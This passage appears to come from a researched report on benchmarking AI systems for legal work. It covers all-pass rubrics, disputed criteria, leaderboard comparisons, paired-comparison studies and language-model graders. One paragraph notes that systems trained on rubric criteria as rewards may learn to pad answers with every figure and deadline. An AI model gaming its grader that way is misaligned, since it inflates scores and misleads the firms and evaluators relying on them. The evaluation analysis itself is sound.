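The rubrics have 9.4 criteria on average, and the attorneys who wrote them considered each one necessary for a correct answer. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations also pass a check. Each question took about four attorney-hours to build, for a total of roughly 1,650 hours. At $400 an hour, that would cost about $660,000.

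The best system in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9 percent of the questions. Scores have since risen. On November 5, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a leaderboard from the company that built the benchmark, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 55.8 percent of the 208 private test questions passed. Three other systems each passed one fewer question.

Longer rubrics are harder to pass. In the paper, the average pass rate was 41.8 percent on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2 percent on those with 13 or more. Questions with longer rubrics may be harder, but more criteria also give a system more chances to fail. Systems also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them conflicting, passing 20.4 percent of those and 29.9 percent of the rest. Those questions had slightly shorter rubrics on average, so rubric length doesn't explain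 the difference. Lawyers often disagree when authorities conflict, so the systems do worst on the questions that come closest to contested ones.

### Why 96 percent of criteria became 27 percent of tasks

The all-pass rule has a much larger effect when a task has 60 criteria than when it has nine. Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in May that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1 percent of a private set of tasks. By November the leading systems met nearly all the criteria but still failed most of the tasks. The table shows four of the best systems from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 private tasks and was last updated on November 19. Two language models grade each piece of work, and Vals averages their results. The last column shows the share of tasks each system would have passed if every task had 60 criteria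 and the system's misses were independent.

| System | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Tasks passed if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.30% | 27.08% | 10% |
| Wonder Full | 96.13% | 23.33% | 9% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.69% | 21.25% | 7% |
| Muse Ember | 95.55% | 25.00% | 7% |

For Gemini 4 Argon, the calculation is:

0.963⁶⁰ = 0.104

It passed more than two and a half times as many tasks as that, which suggests that its misses are concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. One likely reason is that the criteria come in groups, so a system that overlooks one contract in the Crestview folder can miss every criterion about that contract's terms.

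Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a system meets 99 percent of the criteria on the easier half of the tasks and 93.6 percent on the harder half. Its average is still 96.3 percent, but it passes about 55 percent of the easier tasks and 2 percent of the harder ones, or 28 percent overall. This is almost exactly Gemini 4 Argon's result, although the published averages can't show whether its tasks divide this way.

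The gap between 96 and 27 percent is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of the work than it seems. With 60 criteria per task, Gemini 4 Argon misses 2.2 on average. It misses none on 27 percent of the tasks, so it misses an average of about three on the rest. The pass rate doesn't show whether those misses are serious or trivial. Legal Research Bench offers some evidence, because it gives the highest weight to the central legal conclusion of each question. About 41 percent of the failed answers missed at least one criterion of that weight. Drozdov and colleagues add that many of the other failures also mattered, such as a missing statute or controlling case.

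The two measures can also rank systems differently. Muse Ember met fewer criteria than Wonder Full but passed two more tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The all-pass rule favors a system that makes ten mistakes in one memo and none in nine others over a system that makes one mistake in each of the ten. A law firm would prefer the first system if it could tell which memo was bad. Otherwise, a lawyer would have to check all ten memos either way, and one mistake per memo might be easier to fix.

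The clustering could be useful if a firm can predict which tasks are easy. Vals AI reports that systems on its leaderboard passed an average of 30.5 percent of tasks on energy and natural resources, the highest rate of any field. But these averages cover a small set of tasks, so a firm would need to confirm the pattern on its own files before reducing its checking.

### How disputed criteria add up

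Even a perfect system can fail a task if one criterion is wrong. Suppose 1 percent of all criteria are wrong or disputable, and they are spread at random. The chance that a task with 60 criteria contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.45

So even if 99 percent of the criteria were beyond dispute, 45 percent of tasks would have at least one that a competent lawyer could reject. If those criteria are mistakes that no good answer would meet, a perfect system passes only 55 percent of tasks. If each instead requires one of two equally defensible answers and the system picks between them at random, it passes about 74 percent. Under partial credit, the same criteria would lower the system's score by at most one point out of 100.

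A system that drafts the way the rubric writer prefers would lose almost no points, so the all-pass rule could turn a small difference in drafting style into a gap of 20 points or more between equally good systems.

PRBench gives a rough idea of how common faulty criteria are, since the experts who reviewed its criteria disagreed with 6.1 percent of them. At that rate, about two-thirds of rubrics with 17 criteria, the median for its legal tasks, would contain at least one rejected criterion. PRBench gives partial credit, so the effect on its scores is limited. In a test with 60 criteria per task, where a response must meet all of them to pass, 98 percent of tasks would contain a rejected criterion. Keeping 95 percent of those tasks free of faulty criteria would require fewer than one criterion in a thousand to be faulty. The share of PRBench criteria that would mislead a grader is probably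 smaller than 6.1 percent, because some reviewers may have objected only to a criterion's wording or relevance.

According to Vals AI, Harvey has already removed 17 "unsolvable" criteria from the 120 private tasks and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. At about 60 criteria per task, the set would have had about 7,200 criteria, so the 17 were 0.24 percent of the total. But if each was in a different task, 14 percent of the tasks were impossible to pass before the correction. For comparison, the leading system now passes 27 percent.

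Criteria like these are the easiest kind to find, because every system fails them. A contested criterion is harder to spot, because some systems will pass it and others will fail it, which looks like an ordinary difference in skill. A benchmark maker could look for contested criteria by listing those on which the strongest systems disagree and showing them to a lawyer who usually represents the other side. If that lawyer could defend the failing answer, the maker should rewrite the criterion to accept both answers.

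### Comparing two leaderboards

If Harvey's benchmark and Legal Research Bench both measure legal skill, they should rank AI systems in a similar order. Thirty-five systems appear under the same name on both November leaderboards from Vals AI. The rank correlation between their positions is about .66, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Six systems are in the top ten of the 35 on both leaderboards.

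Some systems ranked much higher on one benchmark than on the other. Claude Opus 5.5 tied for fourth among the 35 on legal research but came 23rd on Harvey's tasks. Mistral Large 4 Preview tied for seventh on Harvey's tasks but came 28th on research. Differences like these are reasonable because the benchmarks test different work. On the research benchmark, a system searches the web and case law for an answer, while on Harvey's it works offline on a closed folder of documents and produces finished files.

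A correlation of .66 is only weak evidence that both benchmarks measure legal skill. Stronger models do better at nearly everything, as Kearns found with other tests, so two unrelated tests of office work might also produce similar rankings. Both leaderboards use the all-pass rule and language models as graders, so a system that suits this kind of grading would do well on both. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske recommended comparing tests that use different methods. A ranking by attorneys who graded the same systems' work without a rubric would be a better check.

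Small changes in the setup can also affect scores a lot. In July, Artificial Analysis ran a private set of 120 Harvey tasks with different tools and a single grading model, and required each file to have exactly the right name. The best system, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6 percent of the criteria and passed 14.2 percent of the tasks. Vals warns that the two companies' scores are not comparable. But the missed criteria were again clustered in some of the tasks. If the misses had been independent, the system would have passed only about 2 percent of the tasks.

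### Rubrics for drafting and negotiation

Harvey's public tasks include some contract drafting, such as writing a management services agreement and marking up an engagement letter, according to a catalog entry by Marten (2026), *harveyai/lab*. In June Harvey added 500 tasks on the contract drafting, review and negotiation that a company's own lawyers do. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe these tasks in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*.

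In one example, a client is negotiating a master services agreement, which sets the general terms for a long-term supplier relationship. After several drafts, the other company has sent back a new version. Among other changes, it wants bigger refunds for poor service, the right to terminate after a single bad month, and a 50 percent fee for early termination. The system gets the new version, the earlier drafts, emails that record what each side has conceded, and a playbook, the client's written list of acceptable positions. It has to return a marked-up contract and an internal list of open issues.

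The rubric checks how the system deals with each change:

| What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|
| Accept | The general cap on indemnities, on which the parties now agree |
| Negotiate | The size of the refunds, which is within the system's authority |
| Reject | The right to terminate after a single bad month |
| Escalate to a person | Which state's law governs the contract |

This is a clever way to grade work that has many good answers. A lawyer without the playbook might sensibly accept Delaware law or propose a three-month termination right, but the client's written limits make some of those choices wrong for this client, just as draft A was wrong for the seller of the sensor company. Some of the questions then test whether the system followed its instructions and asked when it should have, which is much easier to grade.

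The rubric does not test whether the playbook is wise. The rubric writer also has to judge what counts as a reasonable counteroffer on the refunds. The all-pass rule applies here too, so a system can fail the whole task because of one such judgment.

Grupen and colleagues also acknowledge that each task covers only one turn in a negotiation, and nobody responds to what the system sends back. A counteroffer that would make the other side walk away can therefore get the same mark as one that would close the deal. They plan benchmarks with an active negotiating partner. In July, Harvey also announced an extension for due diligence in mergers, which resembles the Crestview review more than it resembles drafting.

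### Giving credit for a different good answer

A rubric can allow for several defensible answers if its author plans for them. Nagl recommends giving credit for an argument instead of a result, writing separate paths for alternative solutions, and sending unforeseen answers to a human examiner. These recommendations come from German law exams, but they can work for contracts with some changes.

In the case of the seller's earn-out clause, suppose step A, worth four points, is to choose a standard for the buyer's effort and give a reason that suits the seller. Step B, worth six points, is to name the similar companies that the buyer's effort will be compared with, which makes sense only under the outward-facing standard. A drafter who chooses the inward-facing standard, which compares the buyer with its own past practice, has no such companies to name and can score at most four points out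 of ten.

Dropping step B from the total would reward less work, as in Nagl's exam example, so a better solution is to add a second path with its own six-point step. That step could be to lock in the buyer's practice as of the day of signing, since the buyer could otherwise change it. The table compares a rubric with only the original steps to one with both paths.

| Draft | Original steps only | With both paths |
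|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing, names the similar companies | 10 | 10 |
| Inward-facing, fixes the buyer's practice at signing | 4 | 10 |
| Inward-facing, lets the buyer change its practice freely | 4 | 4 |
| No effort standard, but a minimum yearly budget for the business | 0 | A lawyer decides |

The original steps alone give the second and third drafts the same score, though one protects the seller much better. The last draft follows neither path, but its minimum budget may suit this seller better than any effort standard, since it is easier to prove whether the buyer spent the money. A grader who had only the list would give this draft zero, which is why Nagl wants such answers flagged. If the lawyer accepts the draft, the benchmark maker should add a third path to the rubric and regrade every earlier draft it applies to.

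Someone still has to decide that the two six-point steps are equally demanding. Nagl says that paths should have equal weight for equal performance, even if one is longer. Fixing the buyer's practice may take a sentence, while naming comparable companies may take a page. Lawyers could disagree about this as well, but their disagreement would be in writing, where a reader could find it.

The German rule against counting an error twice can apply here too. A drafter who chooses the inward-facing standard because they wrongly believe Delaware law forbids the other one should lose points only on step A, unless the later step contains a new mistake. The rubric should also include a "not applicable" mark. Without it, a grader may mark the missing list of companies "not met" even though the drafter had no reason to write one, and in an all-pass test that single mark fails the whole task.

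Arguments are harder to give credit for in contracts than in German exam papers, which explain every step, because contract clauses usually come without reasons. To grade the reasoning, a benchmark maker has to ask for a short cover note to the client along with the draft. The note would also help graders distinguish a system that chose the standard for this seller from one that copied the most common clause.

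In a benchmark with pass-or-fail criteria, the simplest solution is to accept both answers in one criterion, such as "Either names the similar companies or fixes the buyer's own practice at signing." This works for two or three known alternatives but becomes unwieldy if each choice leads to different later steps, as when the drafter chooses how to structure the whole deal.

### Arguments for and against rubrics

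Nagl defends rubrics mainly because people can check them. If the developer of a drafting system receives only a grade of 6 out of 10, they have little basis for disputing it. If the grade comes with a list of criteria, the developer can see that the draft lost points for not naming a person to settle accounting disputes, find the passage that does name one, and ask for a correction. A law firm can read the same list and ignore the criteria that don't matter to its clients. Harvey could also remove 17 bad criteria and keep all 120 tasks.

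Rubrics also save scarce expert time. After a lawyer has spent four hours on a question, graders can apply the criteria to every new system without consulting that lawyer again. The criteria also show how a system has improved. An overall ranking could show that one system's memos had become better than another's without showing that the system had only learned to include dollar figures.

The main argument against rubrics is that adding up scores for the parts of a piece of work doesn't always measure the quality of the whole. A contract can contain every required clause and still be bad because two clauses conflict or its terms are so aggressive that the buyer walks away. A rubric writer can add "has no conflicting clauses", but a grader then has to judge the whole document anyway. In one experiment that Nagl reviews, attorneys who compared answers to legal tasks two at a time recovered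 the intended order of quality much better than attorneys who used rubrics.

Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal AI tools, makes a related argument for its own benchmark, CoCoBench. It says that a score based only on binary criteria can hide failures such as naming the right doctrine but applying it wrongly, or citing a real case that doesn't support the claim. This is a fair criticism of a criterion like "mentions the implied covenant of good faith", but a rubric could instead require the answer to explain why that covenant doesn't cover an event the parties could have foreseen. A stricter criterion takes longer to write, and its author has to know in advance which mistake to look for.

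*A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* uses ten general criteria, including factual accuracy, reasoning quality and citation support, to judge research on real disputes. These criteria don't favor one solution in advance, so they leave more room than detailed rubrics do for an unexpected good answer. They also rely more on the grader's judgment, which brings back the disagreements between graders that detailed rubrics are meant to reduce.

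Rubrics can also become training targets. Grupen and colleagues suggest using Harvey's criteria as rewards for training AI systems. A system trained this way may learn what lawyers look for in a deal memo, or it may learn to mention every figure and deadline in case a criterion requires it. Either would raise the share of criteria it meets. Penalties for irrelevant material, like those in PRBench, discourage padding only where the rubric writer expected it.

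Rubrics work best for the parts of a deal that lawyers can check against documents or the client's instructions, such as whether a memo includes the Pinnacle term or a draft stays within the playbook. When the choice is between two good clauses, a rubric's fairness depends on which alternatives it lists. A benchmark maker could apply the all-pass rule only to the checkable criteria and report the criteria that require judgment separately, with the reasons for each verdict. A law firm could then see whether a system had missed a contract or only chosen a different clause.

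## Experiments that compare rubrics with paired comparison

A rubric writer has to say in advance what makes one clause better than another. A lawyer who can't do that may still be able to pick the better of two clauses, and paired comparison relies on this ability. Several research teams have used paired comparison on legal and other professional work, and one of them also had the same lawyers grade with rubrics.

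### How choices become a ranking

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory behind paired comparison in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of a thing varies a little each time they consider it, so someone who compares two similar things repeatedly won't always pick the same one. The closer the two are, the more evenly the choices divide. A researcher can therefore use how often people prefer one thing to another to estimate how far apart the two are. Thurstone applied this to qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as the seriousness of crimes.

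Paired comparison also removes disagreement caused by one grader being stricter than another. The 3.7-point gap between graders T and U in Hufeld's exam study wouldn't have mattered if they had compared the answers two at a time, because a strict grader is strict with both.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952, which is now a standard way to rank AI systems from people's choices. Each item has a strength, s, and the chance that graders prefer X to Y depends only on the two strengths:

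P(X beats Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y))

Researchers usually write the strength as e^θ and report θ, which can be negative.

Suppose 30 lawyers compare three drafts for the seller of the sensor company. The first measures the buyer's effort against that of similar companies, the second measures it against the buyer's own practice at signing, and the third sets a minimum yearly budget.

| Pair | Lawyers' choices | Strengths | Model's prediction |
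|---|---|---|---|
| Similar companies or own practice | 20 to 10 | 4 and 2 | 4 / 6 = 67% |
| Own practice or minimum budget | 20 to 10 | 2 and 1 | 2 / 3 = 67% |
| Similar companies or minimum budget | 24 to 6 | 4 and 1 | 4 / 5 = 80% |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit all three results exactly. If the lawyers had never compared the first draft with the third, the model would still have predicted 80 percent from the other two rows. Researchers can therefore rank many systems without testing every pair.

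The prediction depends on the assumption that all the drafts lie on one scale of quality, but contested drafts may not. If equal numbers of buyer's and seller's lawyers compared the original drafts A, B and C, every pair would split evenly and the model would reproduce the three-way tie. With 20 seller's lawyers and 10 buyer's lawyers, the model would rank C first and A last, and the ranking would mainly reflect which side had more lawyers on the panel.

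### The JudgmentBench experiment

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics and paired comparison with 51 practicing lawyers, whose median experience was ten years. Eleven worked at two large US firms. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited the other 40. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, an earlier Harvey benchmark. One task is to revise an indemnification clause to favor the client, and another is to make a chart comparing three financing options for a board of directors. Harvey also supplied the rubrics, which have 2 to 26 criteria each.

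To test which method works better, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". They told the model to keep each answer at the same level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each task's answer at each level, so two lawyers seldom saw the same text.

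Each lawyer alternated between the methods, scoring an answer at each level with the rubric on one task, then comparing the three answers in pairs on the next, with no ties allowed. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours.

| Measure | Paired comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
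| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation by pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task, ranking the three levels and comparing that ranking with the intended one. The intended order scores 1, an order with two neighboring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a reversed order scores −1. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics did only slightly better than chance. The win rate is the share of individual judgments that favored the higher-level answer, with equal rubric scores counting as half, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

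### Why one gap is so much larger than the other

Paired comparison leads by 0.758 on a scale from −1 to 1, but by only 12.7 percentage points on the win rate. The first lead is much larger because it is based on pooled comparisons. On average, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each lawyer has a two-in-three chance of choosing the better answer, and their errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 92 percent of the time. In the experiment, the pooled comparisons put 91 percent of the pairs of levels in the intended order.

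Pooling helped the rubrics much less, and they put only 57 percent of the pairs in the intended order. Averaging many lawyers' scores removes their individual mistakes, but the average still reflects only what the rubric rewards. If a rubric gives an excellent answer and a good one the same points, adding more lawyers won't separate them.

The rank correlation is therefore the relevant figure for a benchmark with many graders per task. A law firm with one lawyer grading should look at the win rate, because that lawyer would pick the higher-level answer about 67 percent of the time. A majority vote of three lawyers would raise this to only 74 percent.

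The lawyers also agreed with one another less than the correlation of 0.908 might suggest. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others who compared the same levels on the same task in 66.2 percent of cases. Any two lawyers made the same choice 55.3 percent of the time. If each independently chose the higher level with a probability of 66.9 percent, two of them would agree on:

0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557

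So a modest shared preference for the higher level would by itself produce about this much agreement. But these figures compare choices about different versions of the answers. More than one lawyer compared exactly the same texts in only three instances, so the study can't show how often two lawyers agree about the same two drafts, which is the figure a test maker would most want for contested work.

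### How much of the preference was about length

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A grader who always picked the longer answer would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and replaced the weaker one with a new answer at the same level as the old one, but longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 800, the new intermediate answer would have about 2,200. The excellent answers won 43.7 percent of the new comparisons, down from 70.3 percent when the weaker answers were shorter.

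To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With L for the effect of length and Q for the effect of everything else, in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 percent of the original 20.3-point advantage. If the answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57 percent of the time, and the majority of 17 lawyers would pick it about 72 percent of the time instead of 92. The estimate is rough, and the share due to everything else could be anywhere from 6 to 57 percent.

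This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Yang and colleagues note that the quality of legal work often depends on edge cases and detail, which take more words. The new answers may also have differed from the old ones in more than length. And the lawyers weren't clearly more likely to choose the longer answer when the gap in length was bigger, as they might have been if they were judging by length alone.

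Other results suggest that some lawyers judged quickly, using rough cues. At the median pace, a lawyer would finish all three comparisons on a task in under six minutes. The slower half of the evaluations recovered the intended order more often, with a win rate of 70.8 percent against 64.9 percent for the faster half. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice did worst, choosing the higher level 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. These senior lawyers may have paid less attention, or they may prefer shorter advice and disagree with the prompt's standard of excellence. There were only seven of them, so the difference may also be partly chance.

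The follow-up tested only paired comparisons. Rubric scores might also change if the weaker answer were the longer one, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap between the methods would be if length no longer indicated the intended order.

### Whether the rubrics had a fair test

Yang and colleagues examined the scores on individual criteria to find out whether the rubrics failed because the lawyers applied them badly or because the rubrics measured the wrong things. Excellent and intermediate answers received equal points on a criterion 75.4 percent of the time. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1 percent of comparisons and fewer in 10.5 percent. The figures were similar for the other pairs of quality levels.

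Most criteria therefore didn't distinguish the levels. This is plausible for answers that one model wrote from the same documents. Two such answers may both mention a deadline for giving notice, and if the criterion requires only that mention, the answer that also explains the consequences of missing the deadline scores no higher on it. A rubric with two or three criteria also has few ways to separate three levels. Penalties weren't the main problem, since removing them hardly changed the lawyers' results. The scores also weren't all bunched near the maximum.

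Nagl objects that the experiment suited paired comparison. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are good at detecting that. In the sensor-company sale, one draft might define profit carefully but omit the dispute procedure, and another might do the reverse. A rubric records both omissions, whereas a quick overall choice may depend on which one the lawyer notices. Also, nobody had first checked the rubrics against expert-graded answers.

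Yang and colleagues respond to the first point with an experiment on mixed answers, such as ones with excellent precision but intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4 graded 1,500 pairs by both methods. It preferred the answer with the higher average level 58 percent of the time when comparing and 45 percent when scoring. Comparison's 13-point advantage was not detectably different from before. However, no lawyers graded the mixed answers, and telling a model to be less precise does not closely reproduce the differences between answers from two lawyers who noticed different risks.

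On the second point, Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67, or 80 percent, concerned one of the six qualities, and most of those concerned completeness. This partly answers Nagl, because most of the criteria were relevant. It also suggests why the rubrics did badly, since a rubric that mostly checks completeness will miss much of a change in judgment or nuance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

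The intended order is open to doubt. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighboring levels before the study, it picked the higher one in only 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good answers, and in 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues chose small differences so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. But a lawyer who preferred a "good" answer to an "excellent" one may therefore sometimes have been right.

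The study therefore gives good evidence that lawyers detect a general difference in quality better by comparing answers than by using these rubrics. It doesn't show that they find specific mistakes better that way. Suppose a draft sets the profit target at $60 million instead of $6 million. A grader whose rubric includes the correct target would have to look at the number, while a lawyer comparing two polished drafts for two minutes might miss the error.

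### Sixteen professors and 2,918 blind choices

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas and colleagues used paired comparison to rank AI systems against human experts. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools, who all teach from the same casebook, proposed questions that students might ask in office hours. In one question, a person promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway. The researchers chose 40 questions. Each professor answered ten that a colleague had written, spending about three minutes on each answer and doing no research.

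Two Google systems answered the same questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers 2,918 times, picking the one they would rather give a student. Some pairs contained two AI answers, and no professor judged their own work. When a pair had one human answer and one AI answer, the professors chose the AI answer about 75 percent of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56 percent. The professors flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers.

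This is strong evidence about quick, short answers, but weaker evidence about what a professor could write with an hour and a library. The questions were also less contested than the study's theme suggests. The professors who wrote them labeled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. They labeled only seven as involving a vague legal standard and three as lacking a clear rule. The AI systems won about as often in those two groups as elsewhere, but ten questions are too few for a precise comparison.

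Length mattered here too, although the researchers told both systems to stay within the length range of the professors' own sample answers, usually 50 to 108 words. Of the seven text features they measured, length best predicted which answer won. The AI answers still won more often than these features predicted, which suggests that the professors also responded to content, but features the researchers didn't measure could explain part of the remaining advantage.

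### What agreement above a minimum can show

Professors might prefer AI answers because they share a standard or because their many private tastes happen to favor the same systems. To find out which, Salinas and colleagues looked at pairs of Gemini and human answers that at least two professors had judged. They calculated how often two professors made the same choice and compared this with a minimum, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of professors who chose the AI answer. They treat this minimum as the agreement to expect if professors shared a liking for AI answers but otherwise followed private tastes. Agreement tended to be well above the minimum, and they conclude that the professors applied a common standard.

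That conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison. The number of professors who chose each answer determines both the agreement and the minimum, and agreement can never be lower than the minimum. The table shows the case of four professors because the study had about four judgments for each pair of answers.

| How four professors split | Professor pairs who agree | Minimum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
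| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 33% | 0% | 33 points |

The excess appears only when the professors are evenly divided, which is the opposite of what a shared standard would produce. With K professors, of whom m are in the minority, the excess is:

2m(m − 1) / (K(K − 1))

It grows with the size of the minority. If four professors tossed coins, they would agree 50 percent of the time on average. The average minimum would be 37.5 percent, so they would seem to share a standard.

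A better baseline is how often two professors would agree if each independently chose Gemini's answer 75.92 percent of the time, its win rate in the study. That is 0.7592² + 0.2408², or about 63 percent. The professors actually agreed about 77 percent of the time on policy questions, 68 percent on questions about cases and statutes, and 65 percent on both doctrine and hypotheticals. So their agreement was clearly above the baseline on policy questions but only slightly above it on hypotheticals, where lawyers apply rules to new facts. The baseline is approximate because Gemini's win rate may have been slightly different in this subset of the data.

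Another check in the study supports a shared standard more directly. For each professor, the researchers used the other professors' choices to rate the human writers. Professors tended to choose a colleague's answer over an AI answer more often when the others also rated that colleague highly. Private tastes wouldn't produce this pattern. But the writers won between 3 and 51 percent of their comparisons with the AI systems, so much of the shared standard may consist of recognizing weak answers. Professors can agree about which answers are weak and still disagree about which of two strong answers is better.

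### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work from many occupations, gave graders far more time. For its 220 public tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced each one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders explained their choices in detail. They agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

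This figure could have different explanations. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each grader finds it 82 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two graders would then agree on 71 percent of the comparisons. They would agree just as often if 42 percent of the comparisons had an obvious winner and the graders chose at random on the rest. More careful graders would raise the agreement in the first case but not in the second. The graders' written reasons could help distinguish the two cases.

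Researchers still use GDPval's tasks, though not always its human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy AI systems use on such tasks, used a language model to compare each output with the expert's. In a check against human experts, the model's choices matched theirs in 23 of 32 comparisons. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test scores. The expert win rates from 2025 are therefore early results for older systems, but the figure for agreement between professionals doesn't go out of date in the same way.

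### A separate ranking for each lawyer

All these studies combine the choices of many graders into one ranking. In September 2026, Guha presented LegalBench2, a benchmark with tasks from transactional work, litigation, arbitration, civil legal aid and other fields. Guha proposes using its paired choices to build a separate leaderboard for each attorney, and lists this among the research problems the benchmark opens up.

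The project's page, LegalBench V2, gives an example similar to the earn-out. The task is to draft a forum-selection clause (which sets where the parties can sue each other) that favors a technology company hiring a vendor in California. An attorney then chooses between two clauses that other attorneys drafted. The project prefers responses from human lawyers, which would avoid JudgmentBench's reliance on quality levels made by prompting.

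Separate rankings would solve the problem of the three earn-out drafts, since buyer's counsel and seller's counsel would each have their own. A law firm could use the rankings of attorneys whose clients resemble its own. If two systems are first and second on every attorney's list, their lead over the other systems doesn't depend on who graded them.

The drawback is that each ranking depends on far fewer choices. A researcher needs about 96 comparisons to estimate how often one attorney prefers one system to another, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. These would take about three hours at the median pace in JudgmentBench, but more than 96 hours at GDPval's pace, which few attorneys would agree to. A sensible compromise is to start from the combined ranking and adjust it for each attorney only as far as that attorney's choices support.

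A researcher would also have to repeat some of the pairs to check that the attorney chooses consistently. Even if she does, a system can rank higher on her personal leaderboard by copying her habits, including bad ones. If seller's counsel has never heard of a useful protection, the system that suggests it may rank below one that writes what she expects.

### An order without reasons, or reasons with a weaker order

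The two methods give a law firm different information, as the table shows for its earn-out drafts.

| What the firm wants to know | Paired comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Which system's drafts do our lawyers prefer? | Answers this directly | Answers this only if the criteria capture the difference |
| Why did a draft lose? | Shows this only if the lawyer writes down a reason | Shows which criteria the draft failed |
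| Is a draft good enough to send? | Shows this only by comparison with a draft of known quality | Shows this if the firm has set a sound pass mark |
| Can the developer challenge the grade? | Leaves little to challenge without a reason | Lets the developer dispute a criterion or its application |

Nagl thinks the main weakness of paired comparison in exams is that it gives no reasons, because candidates are entitled to an explanation. He also points out that a preference doesn't provide a grade that stays valid when the other candidates change. For example, the best of three bad drafts still ranks first. It would help to include a draft that the firm has already sent to a client, much as GDPval compares AI outputs with an expert's work. The firm would then know whether the system matches that draft, but not whether either is good.

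Rubrics and paired comparison can also be combined. For *LegalRewardBench*, annotators wrote rubrics, and a language model used them to score responses that simple rules couldn't check. The researchers then formed pairs in which the better response scored at least 10 percent higher and was in the top half. Human annotators checked each preference against the rubric, so every preference has a reason. But choosing only pairs with a clear gap removes many on which lawyers would disagree, so the benchmark's agreement of around 80 percent doesn't show how often lawyers would agree on close calls.

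Yang and colleagues suggest letting graders consult a rubric while they compare answers, or working out criteria afterward from the graders' choices. But in a study of US law exams that Nagl reviews, a language model that compared answers using the professor's rubric did no better than one that used it to score each answer separately.

For the 40 earn-out tasks, the firm could first use a short rubric to reject drafts with errors that lawyers on both sides would recognize. Lawyers who represent sellers could then compare the remaining drafts and write one sentence about each choice. The firm should ask both systems for drafts of similar length, so that a preference for longer drafts can't decide the result. The draft with the $60 million target would be rejected before anyone compared its style with another draft's.

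## Language models as graders of contested work

Two lawyers can grade 40 earn-out drafts in a few days, but a public leaderboard requires far more verdicts. In November 2026, the Legal Research Bench leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain listed 91 systems. Each had answered 208 questions with about nine criteria per question, for a total of roughly 177,000 yes-or-no verdicts. At one minute per verdict and $400 an hour, attorneys would charge nearly $1.2 million to grade them all. An LLM judge costs far less and can regrade everything whenever someone corrects a criterion.

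The judge usually receives the task, the answer and something to grade it against, such as a rubric or a reference answer. According to Nagl, judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions that the judges can answer themselves. A judge that can't explain why a seller needs a certain protection is unlikely to flag a draft that lacks it.

Researchers usually conclude that a judge can stand in for an expert if it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another. Some benchmarks test their judges less thoroughly. Nagl lists one from Brazil that used three exam scripts, all of which had passed, and another that compared its judge only with other language models.

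### Comparing a judge with a majority

For Legal Research Bench, three attorneys and three candidate judge models marked the same 341 criteria, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. GPT-5.4, the judge that Drozdov and colleagues chose, matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4 percent of the criteria. They report a figure of 83.4 percent for the attorneys. According to the benchmark's website, GPT-5.4 agrees with the majority more closely than any single attorney does.

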